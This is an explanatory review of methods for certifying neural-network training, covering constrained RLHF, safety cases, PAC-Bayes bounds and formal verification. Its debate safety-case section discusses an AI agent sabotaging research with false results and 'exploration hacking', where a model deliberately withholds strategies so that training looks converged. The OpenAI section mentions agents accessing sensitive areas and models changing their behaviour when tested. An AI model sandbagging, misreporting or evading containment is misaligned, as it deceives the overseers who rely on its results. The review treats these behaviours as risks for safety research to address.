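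### The minimum inside the loop

Chamon and colleagues' algorithm starts with λ = 0 and alternates between two steps. It finds parameters whose Lagrangian is within ρ of the global minimum, then measures the harm and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(H(θ) − c))

The multiplier rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while the model is below it. Finding the best λ is a concave problem for any network, because d is a minimum of straight lines in λ. The difficulty is all in finding θ, which is an ordinary network training problem and NP-hard in the worst case. Chamon and colleagues cite evidence that SGD finds good local minima, but that evidence doesn't give a certifier a value for ρ.

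Even if ρ is zero, the final model may break the limit. In the example, the algorithm picks A whenever λ is below 1 and B whenever it is above 1, so it keeps switching. About half the models it visits are A, whose harm of 0.2 is twice the limit. Chamon and colleagues prove only that a model drawn at random from those visited meets the limit on average, up to small errors. A developer who draws A still deploys a model that breaks the limit.

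The multiplier λ provides a check that doesn't depend on the optimiser. Each update changes λ by at least η(H(θ) − c), so after T updates, harm on the training data, averaged over all the models visited, exceeds c by at most λ/(ηT). With η = 0.01, T = 10,000 and a final λ of 2, the excess is at most 0.02. This bound is harder to predict before the run, because λ grows without limit if the optimiser never finds a less harmful model.

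Training a network almost to completion before every update of λ would take too much computation, so developers usually update the network and λ together. Chamon and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees then no longer hold, but they report good results. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a limit on its loss on adversarially altered images. An ordinary classifier was 85.4% accurate, but its accuracy fell below 15% when an attack changed pixels by up to 1% of their range. The constrained classifier was considerably more robust, and was more accurate on unaltered images than one trained only on altered images. Training it took two to five times as many epochs as training only on altered images. In one run, λ rose above 200 early in training and ended below 0.5.

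### Constrained training of language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. Constrained RLHF adds a limit on the average harm, as scored by another model.

This would be a concave problem if the developer could set the probability of every answer directly. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the best probabilities for a fixed multiplier λ. Up to a factor that makes them add up to 1, they are

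π₀(y|x) × exp((r(x,y) − λh(x,y))/α)

Here π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability of answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, h is the harm score, and α sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Only λ is left to find, so *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reduces the problem to a search over one number.

For example, suppose the original model is equally likely to give a harmful answer or a refusal. The harmful answer has a reward of 1 and a harm score of 1, the refusal scores 0 on both, and α = 1. To limit the probability of the harmful answer to 10%, e^(1−λ) must be 1/9, so λ is about 3.2.

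But developers train weights, and the objective isn't concave in the weights. The formula describes the best policy (the best set of answer probabilities) without showing that training will reach it.

Updating the model and the multiplier together can also make training circle its target. The simplest case is the product xy, where one player changes x to raise it and the other changes y to lower it. The balance point is (0, 0), but each step of size η multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the players are about 145 times further away after a thousand steps. With small enough steps, the average of the points visited approaches the balance point, but as Li and colleagues note, developers deploy the last model, not an average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) adds that developers can't average the parameters of a large model. In the two-weight network, we saw that the average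 of two perfect fits can be a bad fit.

Li and colleagues reduce the circling by basing each update on a prediction of the next gradient. They prove that the last policy then converges to the best one if training can choose any probabilities. For a network, they prove only that the policy converges to within some gap of the best one, and the size of that gap depends on estimation errors and the limits of the network. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, report that methods which update the model and multiplier in turn often fail to converge. They prove that their method can find the best constrained policy to within a similar gap, and they tested it on two sets of human preference data. A developer would have to quantify the gap to base a certificate on either theorem.

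*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty, w × max(0, H − c), which applies only when the average harm H exceeds the limit c. If the loss is between 0 and 1 and some model meets the limit, that model's total of loss plus penalty is at most 1. The model with the lowest total therefore can't exceed the limit by more than 1/w. In the earlier example, w = 10 gives A a total of 1.1 and B a total of 0.3, so minimizing the total selects B. This bound again applies to the global minimum, which training may not reach. It also covers only the average harm. With harm scores between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.01 allows one response in a hundred to get the maximum score.

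### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They consider the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

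People may not be able to check such an agent's work directly, so the developer trains it through debate. In Buhl and colleagues' version, one model supports its answer with a set of subclaims and another assigns probabilities to them. The debate narrows to a single question that a simulated human judge can settle, and the models receive rewards based on the outcome. The rules are meant to make honesty the best strategy for both models. If they do, the developer can argue that models which play well enough are mostly honest. Buhl and colleagues call this an "asymptotic guarantee", meaning an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment.

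The target of training is a global equilibrium, where neither model can increase its expected reward by switching to any other policy. A local equilibrium only rules out gains from small changes by either model. The table lists the premises.

| Premise | Concerns training? | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models with realistic computing power can play close to a global equilibrium | Yes, because training needs a reachable target | A mathematical proof |
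| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Yes | Diminishing returns from further training, and outputs that look roughly reasonable |
| Training can find a global equilibrium in a realistic time | Yes | Fast algorithms for simpler games |
| The equilibrium it found is close to a global one | Yes | Guarantees that the models have explored all highly rewarded strategies |
| Near a global equilibrium, the agent is rarely wrong | No | Proofs about the debate rules, and tests of human judges |
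| The error rate stays low after deployment | Yes | Continued training on the deployed agent's work, with checks that it is set up correctly |
| Rare errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome | No | An offline datacentre that developers regularly reset, and a restricted range of tasks |

Diminishing returns are weak evidence of convergence. Reinforcement learning can stall when the reward is far from its maximum, as in the earlier example of a model that is right one time in a million. A model could also cause such a stall deliberately by avoiding strategies that training would reward, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. Suppose a debater uses a winning counterargument in only one debate in a billion. Ten million training debates would have about a 1% chance of including it, so training would appear to have converged without it.

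Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back good arguments. This test is only as convincing as the extra training, which may also miss the winning strategy. They expect to need new methods that examine the inside of the model.

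They describe their view that exploration hacking is the main obstacle as "mostly a hunch". They also have no good evidence that SGD won't stop at a poor local minimum. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong alignment argument from this sketch, but they hope that better techniques and independent arguments could strengthen it.

### How fast does reinforcement learning find the best policy?

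Debate training would probably use a policy-gradient method, which follows the gradient of the expected reward. The strongest theorems are for small "tabular" problems, where the policy has a separate weight for each action in each situation. In 2019, Alekh Agarwal, Sham Kakade, Jason Lee and Gaurav Mahajan proved that exact policy gradient converges to the best policy in such problems, although the objective isn't concave. They assumed that every situation has some chance of being the starting one. In 2021, Gen Li and colleagues constructed tabular problems where convergence takes exponential time, even when the initial policy chooses all actions with equal probability.

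A simple example shows how training can be so slow. A task has 50 steps, the policy has one weight for each step, and it gets a reward of 1 only if every step is right. At first, it gets each step right half the time. If p is the probability of getting one step right, each weight grows at rate p⁵⁰(1 − p). Because p keeps rising, the policy converges to the best one, but raising p to 90% takes about 10¹⁶ updates with a step size of 0.01. If the policy had to learn from sampled attempts, it would need about 10¹⁵ attempts on average to get its first reward. If pretraining had already raised p to 99%, about 60% of attempts would succeed from the start.

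These theorems don't extend to debate between large networks. In a network, a weight change that improves one answer can make others worse. Each debater's best policy also changes as the other learns, so the two can circle an equilibrium without reaching it, as in the game with payoff xy. Buhl and colleagues cite fast algorithms for tabular games in which one player commits to a strategy first, but call this weak evidence because their own game isn't tabular.

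### Equal loss, different behaviour

Even if training reached a global minimum, we would still not know which one. Suppose a filter should output 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. Its output is w₁u + w₂v, where u and v are its two inputs: u is 1 if the request has a harmful purpose and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 if the request contains a certain keyword and 0 otherwise. In the training data, every harmful request contains the keyword and no harmless request does. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 therefore give zero squared error on that data, so they are all global minima.

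This loss is convex, and gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to a global minimum. Each step changes both weights by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. A run from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), and a run from (−0.4, 0.4) ends at (0.1, 0.9). For a harmful request without the keyword, the filter outputs w₁, so the first run gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.1. The correct output is 1, but the training loss is zero for both filters. A little weight decay would bring both runs close to (½, ½), which still gives the wrong output for that request.

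The same thing happens in real networks. Chamon and colleagues continued training their constrained image classifier on the ordinary loss alone. It ended up less robust than before, but more robust than a classifier trained on that loss from random weights. They concluded that the ordinary loss has minima with different levels of robustness, and that the more robust ones may be hard to reach from a random start.

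The debate safety case allows for this by requiring a low error rate at every approximate global equilibrium, not just the one that training finds. It relies on continued training during deployment to handle new inputs. But it limits how often the agent is wrong, not which decisions it gets wrong. An error rate of 1% allows 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and Buhl and colleagues assume that each error could be the worst possible one. They therefore restrict the argument to uses where a small number of errors can't do much damage.

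### When the loss does not express the goal

The model with the lowest possible loss may also behave worse than one with a higher loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns to predict what human drivers do. Model A predicts the car's position on wide roads slightly better than model B, but assigns a 50% probability to hitting a rare hazard. Suppose the hazard appears in one situation in 100,000, and human drivers always avoid it. Model A's mistake then adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss in those situations, but only 0.000007 on average. An improvement of 0.001 on ordinary roads is more than 100 times as large. Model A therefore has the lower loss, however well training converges and however much data there is.

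In RLHF, small errors in the reward can have large effects. By the formula for the best policy, overrating an answer by 1 multiplies its odds by e^(1/α), or about 22,000 when α = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between training on the true reward and on an imperfect one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/α.

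Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's proposal, Aligned-PAC, replaces the single loss with many separate requirements. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard framework for learning from examples.) Each requirement has its own loss, distribution of situations and threshold for acceptable loss. One might cover ordinary driving and another the chance of a collision near hazards. A model gets no credit for exceeding a requirement, so better lane-keeping can't make up for hitting obstacles. The developer trains the model on some requirements and tests it on others withheld from training.

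They also calculate how much testing this needs. Score each requirement by the square of the amount by which the model exceeds its threshold, with losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. The misalignment gap is the average score over all possible requirements minus the average over the training requirements. To estimate it within ε with probability 1 − δ, their simplest method uses

8 ln(4/δ)/ε²

fresh requirements, with 1/ε examples of each, and the same number of tests drawn from the training requirements. For ε = δ = 0.05, that means 14,023 fresh requirements and about 561,000 examples in total. A more elaborate method reduces the number of examples from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε².

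Even this much testing gives a fairly loose guarantee. If the model meets every training requirement and the estimated gap is zero, its average score over all requirements is at most 0.05, with 95% confidence. Up to 20% of requirements could still exceed their thresholds by 0.5, because 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05. The fresh requirements must also be independent draws from a collection that represents what people want, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave the choice of that collection open. But the test works for any model, whether or not its training converged.

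### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI had just paused training of its latest models after growing reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (IT之家, 2026).

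The guidelines cover technical safeguards, management and the investigation of incidents. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes them in detail:

| Element | What the developer does | What the safety argument relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Reviews training data, adjusts graders, repairs tasks that reward cheating, and tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour | Reviewers finding the faults that matter |
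| Containment | Secures the sandbox and the surrounding infrastructure, and keeps tamper-proof records | The model being unable to get out |
| Monitoring | Looks for known kinds of misbehaviour, and pauses the run automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time | Monitors catching most misbehaviour |
| Internal review | Has someone outside the training team write a dissenting report, and gives each senior reviewer a veto | Reviewers finding flaws and being willing to stop a run |
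| Incident investigation | Runs experiments to find the cause, and publishes the findings | Lessons from one incident helping to prevent others |

IT之家 adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can remove its effects.

None of these elements relies on a claim that training converges. Such a claim would be of limited use, because a convergence theorem describes where the run ends up, and the model could misbehave at any point in the run. The guidelines on data and graders improve the training objective but don't assume that the model will fully achieve it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) likewise lists sandboxes during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally.

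Avoiding a convergence claim doesn't make a safety case convincing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects reviewers to rely on unprincipled judgements under strong pressure to continue, so companies could carry on dangerously with the reviewers' approval. Westover also objects that checks made only before deployment may come too late. OpenAI's guidelines partly avoid this problem, since they apply before and during training.

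## What can be certified without a convergence theorem?

A developer who can't prove that training converges can still check what it produced. These checks can bound the optimality gap of one set of weights, cover every model that training could have produced, or examine only the finished model's outputs. Apart from ordinary testing, most of them work only for small networks or small parts of large ones.

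### Bounding the gap of one checkpoint

If another network with the same architecture has a lower loss than a checkpoint on the same data, the difference is a lower bound on the checkpoint's optimality gap. Yeganegi and colleagues base an audit on this. The auditor fixes the data, architecture and loss function, then builds alternative networks, for example by refitting the checkpoint's last layer exactly or by retraining one block with the rest frozen. An alternative counts only if the complete network has a lower loss than the checkpoint on the same data.

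Audits of a small image-denoising network covered several levels of numerical precision. With 8-bit weights and activations, the best rivals improved the loss by less than 0.003%. With 4-bit weights and activations, the median improvement was 38.5%, and adopting the rivals also improved results on held-out images. The audits and repairs took 0.60 hours of accelerator time, compared with 0.54 hours for training.

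An upper bound on the gap also needs a coverage argument, which is a proof that the rivals would have found an improvement if the gap were large. For squared error, let e be the list of all the network's errors on n examples, so that L = ‖e‖²/(2n). Suppose the auditor can prove that building rival r lowers the loss by at least eᵀQ_r e/(2n), where the matrix Q_r describes which patterns of error that rival can reduce. If the rival is a gradient step on one block of weights, Q_r is proportional to that block's tangent kernel. Let Q be a weighted average of these matrices and I the largest improvement that any rival achieved. I is then at least eᵀQe/(2n), which gives

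L(θ) − L* ≤ L(θ) ≤ I/κ, where κ = eᵀQe/‖e‖²

Yeganegi and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 that learned to copy the outputs of another network of the same class on 24 images, so the lowest possible loss was known to be zero. Eight rivals covered all 240 directions in which the outputs could be wrong. At the last checkpoint, the best rival lowered the loss by 0.635 and κ was 0.109, so the bound was 5.8, compared with a true gap of 2.96. Over five checkpoints, the bound was between 1.74 and 3.02 times the true gap. Using the smallest eigenvalue of Q in place of κ protects against every possible pattern of error, but raises the bound to between 480 and 6,449 times the gap.

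This experiment confirms that the calculation works, but the bound adds no information there. The proof bounds the whole loss, so I/κ can never be smaller than L(θ), which can be measured directly. A version for losses whose minimum is above zero can be more informative, but it needs an extra condition on the errors of the best network. A linear output layer meets that condition. For one trained on frozen features of handwritten digits, the bound was typically 4.8 times the true gap between the loss and its minimum, and at worst 6.1 times. However, ordinary least squares gives the exact minimum for such a layer. A nonlinear network would need a separate proof of the condition.

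Without coverage, passing many audits proves little. Yeganegi and colleagues construct a ReLU network with two neurons, one dead on every example and the other inactive on one example, so no choice of output weights can fit that example. The training run matches an endless series of exact refits of the output layer, each with a lower loss than the last. Its loss still converges to a positive number, even though other weights would give zero loss.

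### Exact convex versions of small networks

L* can be calculated exactly for some small networks. In 2020, Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen showed that training a ReLU network with one hidden layer and weight decay is equivalent to solving a convex problem if the network is wide enough.

The two-weight network with the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) illustrates the idea. Among all weights with the same product v = ab, the penalty is smallest when a and b have the same size, and it then equals λ|v|. The lowest penalised loss is therefore the minimum of

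½(v − 1)² + λ|v|

which is convex in v, although the original loss isn't convex in a and b. For λ = 0.1, the minimum is 0.095, at v = 0.9. The loss at the saddle is 0.5, so the gap there is exactly 0.405.

A ReLU neuron with several inputs is harder to handle, because its output is linear in its weights only while it stays active on the same examples. The convex problem has separate weights for every possible pattern of examples on which a neuron is active or inactive, with linear constraints that keep the weights consistent with their pattern. For 100 examples with 10 features each, there can be almost 4 trillion patterns. If the number of features is fixed, the number of patterns grows polynomially with the number of examples. But it grows very quickly with the number of features, so the result doesn't conflict with the NP-hardness of training.

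Duality can give a lower bound on L* without solving the whole problem. Yeganegi and colleagues apply it to adapters, which are small ReLU networks trained on top of a frozen model. With half the summed squared error as the loss, and y as the list of correct answers minus the frozen model's predictions, any list of numbers ν gives the lower bound

yᵀν − ½‖ν‖²

provided it passes one test. For every neuron with weights of length 1, the inner product of ν with the neuron's outputs on the data must be no larger than λ in size. In the two-weight example, ν = 0.1 gives 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.095, which is the exact minimum. In 36 random problems whose features had rank two, the best lower bound and the best adapter's loss typically differed by less than 0.01%. With many features the test becomes difficult, because it has to cover every pattern of active examples. The bound also treats the frozen model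 as fixed, so it doesn't show whether retraining that model would help.

### Bounding every possible run

Other certificates cover all the models that training could have produced if the data had been different. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues replace each weight with an interval that contains its value in every such run. At each training step, they bound every example's gradient over these intervals, allow for the worst permitted changes to the data, and adjust the intervals to include every possible update. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) computes the gradient bounds by bounding each layer's outputs in turn, then working backwards through the network to bound the derivatives. *FullCert* (2024) also uses intervals, then checks whether every model in the final set gives the same prediction for a given input.

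If a property holds for all weights in the final intervals, it holds for every run covered, whether or not any of them converged. The runs must share starting weights, order of examples and settings such as the learning rate. With the interval calculations, training typically takes less than twice as long.

The intervals can be far too wide, even for a convex loss. Take a model with one weight θ and 1,000 examples, where each example x has the loss ½(θ − x)². Suppose an attacker may increase one example by up to 1. The mean of the data, and therefore the final weight, can change by at most 0.001. The gradient is θ minus the mean, so a larger θ has a larger gradient, and gradient steps bring runs with different weights closer together. But interval arithmetic ignores this relationship and combines the smallest weight with the largest gradient. Each step therefore multiplies the interval's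 width by 1 + η and adds 0.001η. With η = 0.01, the interval is about 21 wide after 1,000 steps, roughly 20,000 times wider than necessary.

Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data. For some losses, including squared error, they also give an exact version that expresses the entire training run as an optimisation problem with binary variables. Solving this problem is NP-hard, and it needs roughly one binary variable per neuron for each example at each step. A network with 16 hidden neurons trained for 100 steps on batches of 500 would need about 800,000.

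### From possible runs to new data

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses these intervals to bound the expected difference between the training loss and the population risk. The result is a form of stability bound that doesn't need the smoothness constants or shrinking step sizes of the earlier bounds for non-convex losses.

Suppose the intervals cover every model that training could produce after someone replaces up to k of the n training examples. Running a new example through the network with these intervals gives a range for its loss. Let U_k be the average width of that range over new examples. A small U_1 shows that training is stable on this particular dataset, but the generalisation theorem averages over all the datasets the developer might have drawn. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore also use the widths for larger k, with less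 weight on datasets that are further away. Their bound is approximately

C × (largest value of U_k e^(−k/√n) over all k)

For 95% confidence, C is about 3.9 for any dataset size, though estimating the average widths from a sample adds some uncertainty. With 500 training examples, the weight on U_k is about 0.37 when k = 22 and 0.01 when k = 100, so the intervals must stay fairly narrow even when dozens of examples change.

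They must also stay bounded when every example changes, and gradient clipping helps with this. With a learning rate of 0.05 and gradients clipped at 0.1, as in several of the experiments, no weight can move more than 0.5 in 100 steps, whatever the data.

The certified networks were small, most with one hidden layer of 16 neurons and trained on 500 examples. The one for handwritten digits took 50 numbers as input, so it had fewer than 1,000 weights. Others classified photographs or social-media posts using features from a frozen ResNet-18 or language model, so the certificate covers only the small classifier trained on those features. Computing the bounds took a few seconds in the reported timings. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report that the bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than others with a valid proof, but became looser with more layers or longer training.

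The main bound also applies to an average over possible datasets, while a developer deploys one model trained on one dataset. A version for that model is much weaker. With 500 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is at least 56 times the largest certified difference in loss between models trained on any two datasets. So if the loss is always between 0 and 1, that difference must be below 0.018 for the bound to be informative.

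### Testing the finished model

Testing a model on new data doesn't require access to its weights or any knowledge of how it was trained, so it works for models of any size. If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes N trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. For 10,000 trials, this probability is 5% when p is about 0.03%. A developer who sees no failures in 10,000 trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.03%.

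This limit applies only to the distribution the trials came from. An attacker who searches for bad inputs may succeed far more often. The limit may also be too high for a widely used model, since a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 300 failures in every million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. The limit also depends on how many failures the grader recognises, and it doubles to 0.06% if the grader misses half of them at random.

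Testing many checkpoints and keeping one that passes makes it more likely that the checkpoint passed by luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on separate sets of 10,000 trials, and each has a true failure rate of 0.03%. Each has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the checkpoints. After no failures in 10,000 trials, the upper limit that can be certified for the failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 0.06% for 20 checkpoints, and to 0.1% for 1,000. The increase is small, but the developer has to count every checkpoint tested, including the discarded ones.

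Yeganegi and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulation of audit calibration. The calibrated guarantee held 95.3% of the time when they fixed a procedure in advance, but only 40.5% of the time when they used the calibration data to pick the best of 20 procedures. With the Bonferroni correction, it held 98.1% of the time.

The correction assumes that the developer chose the checkpoints without looking at the test results. If the developer retrains the model to remove a failure found in the trials, the new model needs new trials, because the developer has effectively trained on the old ones.

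### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in 1998, let a developer estimate performance on new data without setting any data aside. They apply to a network with random weights, such as the trained weights plus noise. Let Q be the distribution of these weights, and let P be another distribution that the developer chose before seeing the data. In one standard form, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error rate on new data is at most

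average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

Here n is the number of training examples, and KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. The inequality holds for every Q at once, so it applies regardless of how training set the weights or whether training converged.

If P and Q add normal noise of standard deviation σ to the starting weights θ₀ and the trained weights θ, the divergence is ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2σ²). The bound is therefore best when the weights have moved little and the network still works with a lot of noise. For a distance of 10, σ = 0.1, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.22. If the noisy network makes no errors on the training data, its error rate on new data is at most about 22%.

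In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to get informative bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. For one network with about 470,000 weights trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, the bound on the error rate was about 16%, while the measured error rate was about 3%. Like a test on held-out data, a PAC-Bayes bound assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. The bound also applies to the network with random noise added to its weights, so a developer who deploys the trained weights without noise needs a further argument to certify them.

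### Proofs about every input

Formal verification can rule out failures on inputs that nobody has tested. A verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a limit on the outputs, and tries to prove that the network's output stays within the limit for every input in the region. For a robot's controller, the region might contain all sensor readings within some range.

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. Many verifiers therefore use a convex relaxation, which replaces the set of values the neurons can take with a larger convex set. If every point in the larger set satisfies the limit being verified, the network does too. If some point doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce those values.

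Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons that both compute max(0, x), and it outputs the first minus the second. The output is always zero. The usual linear relaxation lets each neuron take any value between max(0, x) and (x + 1)/2. At x = 0, one neuron could then be ½ and the other 0, so a verifier using this relaxation can't rule out an output of ½. Splitting the input range at zero solves the problem, because each neuron is exactly linear on either side. But if 100 neurons in a larger network each need such a split, there may be 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰.

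In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues called this limitation a "convex relaxation barrier". They found that even the best possible convex relaxation that treats each neuron separately often leaves a large gap between what a verifier can prove and what attacks can achieve. Proving more requires either splitting the problem into cases or tracking how neurons depend on one another.

*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) tracks these relationships with a doubly non-negative relaxation, which describes each neuron by two non-negative numbers, p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x), where x is now the neuron's input before the ReLU. These satisfy p − q = x and pq = 0. The relaxation treats products such as p₁p₂ as separate unknowns. A semidefinite relaxation requires these unknowns to be consistent with squares being non-negative. The doubly non-negative relaxation also requires each unknown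 that stands for a product of two non-negative numbers to be non-negative.

In the example with two identical neurons, the semidefinite relaxation without this extra rule still allows an output of ½. With the rule, the relaxation is exact. Both neurons have the same input, so p₁ − q₁ = p₂ − q₂. Multiplying this by p₁, and then separately by p₂, gives

p₁² = p₁p₂ − p₁q₂ ≤ p₁p₂

p₂² = p₁p₂ − p₂q₁ ≤ p₁p₂

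Adding the two lines gives (p₁ − p₂)² ≤ 0, so the two neurons must have the same value and the output must be zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on small networks with random weights. For 100 networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, its bound matched the exact answer 95% of the time. They don't yet know whether the relaxation stays this tight for larger, trained networks. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) studies when a related relaxation is provably exact, but only for one-hidden-layer networks in which each neuron shares inputs with at most one other.

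The doubly non-negative relaxation is convex but very large. A standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by writing the matrix of products as a thin matrix times its own transpose. This makes the problem non-convex, so the solver can stop at a local minimum, which doesn't give a valid bound. They therefore search separately for a proof that the solution is a global minimum. Depending on the network's size, the solver found the global minimum in 84% to 100% of cases, and the search never accepted a solution that wasn't a global minimum. But this search is as large a problem as the original relaxation, so the full method doesn't yet scale to larger networks.

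Even a fast and exact verifier would need a mathematical description of the inputs and of what counts as a failure. A range of sensor readings and a limit on a steering angle are easy to write down. For a language model, nobody has a formula that separates answers that help with an attack from answers that don't.
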